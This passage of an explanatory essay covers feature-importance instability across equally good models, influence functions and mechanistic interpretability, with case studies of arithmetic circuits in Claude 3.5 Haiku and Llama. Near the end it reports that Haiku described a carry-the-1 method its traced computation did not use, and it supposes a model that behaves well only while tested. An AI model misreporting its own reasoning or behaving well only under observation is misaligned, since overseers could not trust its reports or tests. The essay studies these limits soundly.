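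These ratios depend on further assumptions, and some are rough. At a correlation of 0.9, the boosting formula gives 5.3, but the measured ratios were 2.0 for trees with one split, 1.3 for trees of depth three and 1.9 for trees of depth six. Caraker and colleagues did not test the results for the lasso or the random forest. A lasso with a light penalty can keep several correlated features, so its ratio isn't always infinite. The forest's ranking can still be unstable when its ratio is near 1, because a tiny difference in importance is enough to reverse the order.

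For their order to flip, correlated features must also be similar in importance. In a set of real consumer loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the order never changed. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets. In 52 of the data sets, at least one correlated pair flipped more than 10% of the time.

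### What each choice costs

An analyst who gives up stability can report the feature ranking for her current model, but retraining may reverse it. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with five correlated income features, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the refused applicants, the main reason for the refusal depended on which model the lender used.

She could give up faithfulness and always rank the same feature first, but if two features play identical roles, that order would be wrong for half of the models.

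The remaining option is to give up completeness and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend this and propose DASH, which trains many models, averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them, and treats features as tied if their averages are too close to separate. In their simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the flips within correlated groups to below 1%. Real data can require many more models. For two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, the ranking still flipped about 30% of the time with 25 models, and they estimate from their formula that reaching 5% would take about 120.

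DASH also discards information about the model in use. In the town, averaging over equal numbers of models A and B gives stated income and the tax record the same importance. This is a fair summary of what the data can support, but it describes neither model.

Conditional Shapley values already give this tie for every model in the town, so the Rashomon property fails for them there and the theorem doesn't apply. When the correlation is imperfect, good models can make slightly different predictions on real inputs, and the order of the features by conditional value can then change between models too. Caraker and colleagues prove that this can happen when the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. Their experiment on this point used SHAP's interventional mode, which follows the marginal rule, and they say it isn't a definitive test of conditional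 values.

### One deployed model or all good models

Hancox-Li argues that an explanation meant to reveal a real pattern should hold across equally good models. If race is unimportant in one accurate model but important in another, the first model is poor evidence that race is unimportant in the world. This also matters to people who only want better predictions, because they use explanations to decide which data to collect and which features to build next.

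The argument sets a minimum requirement for such explanations, but an explanation can meet it without showing a cause. For example, any accurate model of the pneumonia data would assign asthmatics a lower risk, and any accurate model of the parcels has to use the scale's error.

A rejected applicant, by contrast, needs an explanation of the model the bank used. If her tax record decided the matter under model B, knowing that model A would have relied on her stated income doesn't help her. Rawal and colleagues defend this view, which they call *model relativism*. They object to tests that compare every explanation with one fixed "correct" answer, because such tests reward a method for hiding how equally good models differ.

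Hancox-Li accepts that explaining the model in use is sometimes enough, such as when the audience is experienced data scientists. But people who are refused credit tend to hear an explanation as a justification, and they may feel misled if they later learn that a hundred equally good models would have led to different explanations. Explaining only the model in use also creates a moral hazard, because a company can choose, from many accurate models, the one whose explanation looks best to customers or regulators, for example one in which sex and race seem not to matter. The explanation would be true of the model but would conceal how the company chose that model.

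A bank can meet both demands by telling the applicant what its own model did and publishing the range of reliance across good models. The range can't replace the individual explanation. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a refusal notice could name income and the ratio of debt to income as joint reasons if their order is unstable. Such a notice would be accurate about the class of models, but if the bank used model B, it would lead some applicants to correct an entry that has no effect.

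The same distinction limits a claim by Caraker and colleagues about fairness audits. They call the result of a single-model audit a coin flip when a stand-in for a protected feature is correlated with an equally important feature. This is true when each auditor trains their own copy of the model. But two auditors who examine the same deployed model, with the same method and enough background data, should get the same ranking. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere when they say that the theorem describes the set of good models, not one fixed model.

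### Tracing a prediction to training examples

All these comparisons concern features. Finding out which past borrowers are responsible for a prediction instead requires removing one training example, retraining the model, and seeing how the prediction changes.

Suppose the bank's files include twelve borrowers over seventy, five of whom defaulted, and its model gives every applicant over seventy that group's default rate, 5/12 or about 42%. Without one of the five who defaulted, the rate would be 4/11, or about 36%. That borrower's record therefore raises the predicted risk of every applicant over seventy by about five percentage points.

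Retraining a large model once for each example is too expensive. *Influence functions*, which come from the statistics of the 1970s and which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model:

change in f(x) when example z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇f(x) shows how the prediction responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and ∇L(z) shows the same for the loss on example z. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around the fitted parameters. The approximation is good for simple models but can be poor for deep neural networks. Later methods, such as datamodels (2022), train many models on random subsets of the examples and learn to predict a model's output from the list of examples in its subset.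 TRAK (2023) approximates this with less computation, using gradients from a small number of models.

A PDP can show that the predicted risk jumps at seventy, but it can't show that twelve records caused the jump. Even if the background data includes those records, they only supply values for the other features. Removing one of them from the background data changes the average slightly but doesn't change the model. A surrogate has the same limitation because an analyst fits it to the model's outputs. If two different sets of loans produced the same model function, every PDP and surrogate computed from the same background data would be identical for both, even though different loans led to the predictions.

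## Same outputs, different steps: what queries can show about internal computation

Suppose the bank replaces its lending program with one that gives every possible applicant the same score as before but computes it by different steps. If the analyst draws her PDPs, calculates her Shapley values and fits her surrogates again, she will get the same results. This follows from two premises:

1. A model-agnostic method uses only a model's outputs for the inputs it queries. If two models have the same function, the method therefore gives the same result for both, provided that the background data and any random choices stay the same.
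2. Different computations can produce the same function.

So no model-agnostic method can establish which computation took place.

For example, a program could compute x² − y² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, or by multiplying x − y by x + y. If x is 7 and y is 5, squaring produces the intermediate results 49 and 25, while multiplying produces 2 and 12. Both programs return 24. The PDP for x is x² minus the average of y², whichever program the analyst queries. No query can distinguish the two programs, because they return the same output for every input. Models A and B in the town return the same outputs only for real applicants, so an off-data query can distinguish them.

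Another program could do no arithmetic. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9, it could store the 100 answers in a table and look them up. Within that range, it computes the same function as the formulas. For x = 12, the formulas still work but the table has no entry, so a user can tell this program from the others only by querying inputs outside the range.

On a computer, the two formulas don't compute exactly the same function, because computers round. If x is 100,000,001 and y is 100,000,000, the right answer is 200,000,001. Multiplying x − y by x + y gives exactly this in standard double-precision arithmetic. Squaring first gives 200,000,000, because x² has too many digits to store exactly. This query reveals a difference in the steps, but only because the steps lead to different outputs.

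Two models can compute different functions and still get the same explanation. A PDP with 20 grid values and 1,000 background rows is computed from a model's outputs on 20,000 inputs, so any two models that agree on those inputs have the same PDP.

### Networks that reach the same answers in different ways

People can easily write programs that produce the same outputs through different steps. To find out whether trained networks also differ in this way, researchers have to look inside them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a replacement model whose internal units are easier to interpret than the original neurons, and traced how these units influence one another as the model computes the answer.

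"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum. Units that respond to "something near 36 plus something near 60" activate units that represent a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Units that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activate units that represent a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

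Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model to check that it relies on these units. The last-digit units are also active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced those units with the ones for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

A pupil who carries the 1 also gets 95. If the pupil and the model always add correctly, they would give the same answers for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Tracing can distinguish their methods, but Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the replacement model captures the original imperfectly.

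*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, gives a different account of addition in another language model, Llama 3.1 8B. According to Goodfire, Llama represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10, 100 and so on, each as a position on a circle. To add 6 and 8, it computes the remainders of the sum in parallel: 0 for division by 2, 4 for division by 5 and 4 for division by 10. Together with the larger circle, these identify the sum as 14. The two accounts may be more similar than they look, because the remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, and the large circles, which Goodfire describes as somewhat imprecise, resemble the path for rough size.

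*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The researchers could also draw each internal neuron's activity as a picture.

The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same structure with new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the internal pictures were a patchwork, and symmetry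 appeared only in the final layer. Changing certain single weights in the bred network altered the height of the mouth or closed one eye, while such changes in the trained network only distorted the skull.

The two networks match on the pixels of the picture, but they may not compute the same function. A pixel's two position coordinates determine its distance from the centre, though an analyst could query combinations that no pixel has, such as a central position with a large distance. The networks might well differ on these inputs, as the models do in the town, and someone who looked only at pictures of the skull wouldn't see the difference.

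### The clock and the pizza

An older example comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 5 + 10 = 3. Networks that learn this task place each number at a point on a circle. Nanda and colleagues concluded in 2023 that their network added the two angles. Zhong and colleagues (2023) named this method the *clock* and reported that some networks used another, the *pizza*, which takes the midpoint between the two points. If the numbers have angles α and β, the methods compute

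- clock: (cos(α + β), sin(α + β))
- pizza: ½ (cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β)

The pizza algorithm works because all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 5 and 10 add up to 3, as do 1 and 2. The midpoint of 5 and 10 lies in the direction of 7.5, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1.5.

Two papers from 2025 dispute the contrast between clocks and pizzas. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are versions of one algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the network picks the candidate that best fits all the groups. The paper compares the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

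Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the clock doesn't occur naturally. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of first-layer neurons, and the pattern matched that of the pizza's midpoints. Hundreds of newly trained networks of the two designs also gave nearly the same results.

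This example therefore no longer shows that the two designs learn different methods. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a difference in a simpler network that receives its two inputs side by side. It represents the two positions on the circle separately, which takes four numbers instead of two. The researchers still count this as the same class of computation, because adding the four numbers in pairs gives the midpoint. Whether two networks compute something "in the same way" therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

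### What outputs can rule out

Outputs are still evidence about the computation. If changing x2 changes a program's output, the program must read x2. If a model always adds two-digit numbers correctly, it must compute more than their rough size.

Errors can also provide evidence about a model's internal steps. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered correctly in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 in all three. They conclude that GPT-3 used different algorithms for different kinds of object. The outputs rule out the possibility that GPT-3 extracted the right three numbers from both questions and then added them in the same way. But it could also have used the same addition for both after extracting a wrong number from the question about animals.

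Queries can rule out many computations in this way but can't narrow them down to one, because anyone can add steps that cancel out to a program, such as adding the number of open accounts and subtracting it later. To narrow the possibilities further, an analyst has to know something about how the model works before she queries it.

### Recovering a network's weights from queries

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that an analyst who knows a model is a fully connected ReLU network can often recover the number of neurons, their arrangement and their weights by querying it. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

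The function of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off. The method uses them as follows:

1. Query inputs along random lines and search for points where the slope of the output changes.
2. Query inputs around each of these points to find the direction of the crease.
3. Check whether the crease continues straight far away. If it does, it belongs to a neuron in the first layer, and its equation gives that neuron's weights up to a constant factor.
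4. Follow the other creases, which bend where they cross the crease of a neuron in an earlier layer. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons.

Queries can't determine every weight, even in a network with one neuron. The functions 3·ReLU(2x − 4) and 6·ReLU(x − 2) are both zero up to x = 2 and then rise with a slope of 6. Queries reveal where the slope changes and that it becomes 6, but not how the network divides the 6 between the weights before and after the neuron. They also can't reveal the order of the neurons in a layer. Neither detail matters much for understanding the network.

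Rolnick and Körding very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. Some weights can't be recovered because they have no effect on the output, for example if one of two connected neurons is always off when the other is on. The method needs exact outputs, so a company could defeat it by adding a little noise to them.

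Results are more limited for language models, which use *attention* to move information between words. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) cites a method that recovers a single attention unit, or head, with a number of queries proportional to d², where d is the dimension of the input. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) points out that different attention weights can represent the same function, so it aims to recover only certain combinations of them. Even those combinations cannot always be recovered, because if one layer makes the vectors for all the words identical, the outputs carry no information about the attention scores in later layers.

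*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a more general link between outputs and internals. Under certain technical conditions, if two models behave identically, an invertible linear map and a shift convert the final-layer representations of one model into those of the other. The theorem still allows large differences in the earlier layers, which is where the two skull networks differ.

Different computations can produce the same function, but these results show that within a narrow class of models, very few can. Queries can't show that a model belongs to that class, however. Suppose a postal program contains the rule "charge nothing up to 2 kg, and 6 euros for each kilogram above that". It computes the same function as the network with one neuron, so Rolnick and Körding's method would wrongly report a neuron in it.

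A PDP falls far short of this kind of recovery because it is an average. Rolnick and Körding need the exact output at each of many carefully chosen inputs, whereas a PDP might turn 20,000 outputs into 20 averages. Take the model f = ReLU(x1 + x2), with both features spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1. Each ICE curve for x1 has a crease at −x2, so a set of these curves would be a strong clue to how the model works. But the creases are in different places, and averaging smooths them into

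PD_1(x) = (x + 1)²/4.

The model g = (x1 + 1)²/4 + (x2 + 1)²/4 − 1/3 has no neurons, no creases and no interaction between x1 and x2, but both of its PDPs are identical to those of f. The plots don't determine which function the model computes here, so they can't determine the steps it takes to compute it.

### More than one account of the same network

Someone with full access to a program can see whether it computed 49 and 25 or 2 and 12. For a neural network, she can read every weight and record every intermediate value, but a list of millions of numbers isn't much of an explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) defines *mechanistic interpretability* as explaining a network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Researchers in this field look for a simpler algorithm that describes what the numbers do.

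Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an algorithm is unique in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible *circuit*, a part of the network that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves.

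They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, one can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, and more than 45,000 in total.

A circuit that can compute XOR alone may not be what the full network relies on, so Méloux and colleagues also tried an approach that intervenes on the network. They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to the steps of each. They counted a match as perfect if replacing the neurons' values with those from another input always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

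The number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network. The median was 38 with two neurons per layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer neurons were then available for each gate.

These networks are tiny, but researchers have found similar problems in larger ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that analysts make when they look for a circuit. Its evidence from circuits was not robust to these choices, and the circuits it found weren't functionally interchangeable. The dispute over clocks and pizzas is another example, since the two sides disagreed even though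 both could see all the weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence, whether the explanations are behavioural or mechanistic. Access to the internals still makes a big difference. If a researcher thinks that certain units compute the last digit of a sum, she can change them and see whether the last digit changes. Someone who has only the outputs can't do this test. Such tests eliminate some explanations, though experiments by Méloux and colleagues show that many others can remain.

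### When the steps matter

If we knew a model's output for every possible input, we could predict its behavior without knowing its internal computation. For most models, we know the outputs only for inputs someone has tried, but we can use the steps of the computation to predict others. A program that looks up x² − y² in a table of 100 pairs and one that calculates it agree on every pair in the table. We can see from the code that only the second will work for x = 12, which isn't in the table.

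Reading the steps can also reveal rare failures. In the sum 44,445 + 55,555, a carry passes through all five digits. Only about one in 22,000 random pairs of five-digit numbers has this property if we allow leading zeros, so testing 1,000 random sums would probably miss a mistake in such cases. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small language model to add, then verified its algorithm and the circuit that carries it out, including such edge cases. They report that the model has no known failure modes. Verifying a large model would be far harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that mechanistic analyses are often incomplete, can scale poorly, and are still far from supporting reliable safety guarantees.

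Someone who wants to repair a model also needs to know which parts do what. Goodfire found that Llama uses the same units to add numbers and to work out which month comes six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. If Llama made mistakes with months, altering the shared units might damage its arithmetic too, while altering the conversion to months probably wouldn't. In Goodfire's experiments, changing the shared units changed the predicted month, but the changes had to be many times larger than the units' normal values.

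Kumar and colleagues expect internal differences to affect further training too. Small changes to the bred network's weights mostly produced other plausible skulls, while changes to the other network's weights produced distorted ones. Since training also changes weights, they infer that a network like the bred one would learn related pictures more easily. This seems plausible, but the experiment with single weights doesn't test it directly.

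The steps matter most when someone wants to know whether a model reasons as it is supposed to. After Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. When they traced the computation for this conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before and no sign of that method. Their explanation is that the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add separately. The sum and the reply are both outputs, and one would expect the same outputs from a model that did carry the 1.

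A model can also reach a correct answer by several routes at once. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same model answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it both works out that the state is Texas and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the units for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the step through Texas affects the output.

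Anthropic's broader reason for this kind of research is that seeing a model's mechanisms would let people check whether it is aligned with human values and deserves their trust. A model with good aims and one that behaves well only because someone is testing it could give identical answers throughout the test. Queries could separate them only if someone found an input on which their answers differ.

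### When the function is enough

A rejected loan applicant can contest the decision without knowing the model's internal steps. If the bank's model would have approved her with an income of 34,000 euros instead of 31,000, that is true whatever steps the model uses. Bordt and colleagues count counterfactual explanations like this one among the few with a clear meaning, but add that such an explanation need not apply to any other applicant.

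The function is also enough to decide whether a model's output depends on a forbidden input. An auditor can test for dependence on sex by changing only that entry in each application. A single changed score proves that the output depends on it. Proving that it doesn't is harder, because the auditor can't try every possible application. But an auditor who can inspect the program and sees that it never reads the entry can rule out dependence without any queries.

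Suppose instead that the program adds a number for sex in one step and subtracts it in another. The entry for sex then has no effect on anyone's score. The program would comply with a rule against decisions that depend on sex, but it would break a rule against processing the entry at all. No set of queries could reveal the violation.

Rudin's proposal to replace black boxes with readable models would avoid this problem. If the bank publishes a short scoring formula, applicants can check both the function and the steps. This is a good solution where such a formula is accurate enough, but it doesn't help people who want to understand an existing language model.

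### Is a description of behaviour an explanation?

Some philosophers hold that we can explain a model's output without knowing its steps. Watson defends this view using James Woodward's account of causal explanation. He imagines a patient called Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. According to Woodward, an explanation has to meet three conditions:

- Its general claims, and its description of the case, are at least approximately accurate.
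- It implies that the outcome occurs if someone sets the cause to its actual value.
- It says correctly how the outcome would differ if someone set the cause to some other value.

Jack's doctor could meet these conditions with queries alone. Suppose she lowers the heart rate in Jack's record, leaves everything else unchanged, and the diagnosis disappears. Watson says she may then conclude that Jack's heart rate was causally responsible for the model's diagnosis. This explains the output, and the explanation is equally correct for every program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It doesn't explain why the model responds to heart rate as it does, which depends on its training and internal computation. It also doesn't show that Jack's heart rate has anything to do with the disease.

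Other philosophers set a lower standard for explanations that refer to internals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory needs to predict what we can observe but need not correctly describe what we cannot. On this view, researchers can use the units they find inside a network to predict and control it without claiming that these are the network's real concepts. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position, that if an explanation lets people predict and change what a network does, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

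This attitude is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a model's arithmetic, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether Haiku really carried the 1. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers want to answer such questions about what happens inside a model, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists distinguishing a model's actual computations from stories people have imposed on them as one of the field's main challenges. Changing the units for 6 plus 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998, which is some evidence that this story isn't just imposed. Nobody could have got that evidence from the model's inputs and outputs alone.
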